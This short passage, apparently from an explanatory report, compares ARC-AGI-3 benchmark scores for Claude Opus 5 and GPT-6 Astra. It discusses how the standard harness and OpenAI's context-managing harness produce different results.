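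The gap has narrowed quickly. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model and carries out its moves. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

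The higher result shows that GPT-6 Astra can handle nearly all of these games if suitable software helps it keep track of what has happened. The lower result is the fairer comparison between models. Neither compares the model with a person on equal terms, because human memory automatically selects what to keep. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what the model lacked under the standard harness was a good way to manage its notes, not the ability to work out a rule from what it had seen.
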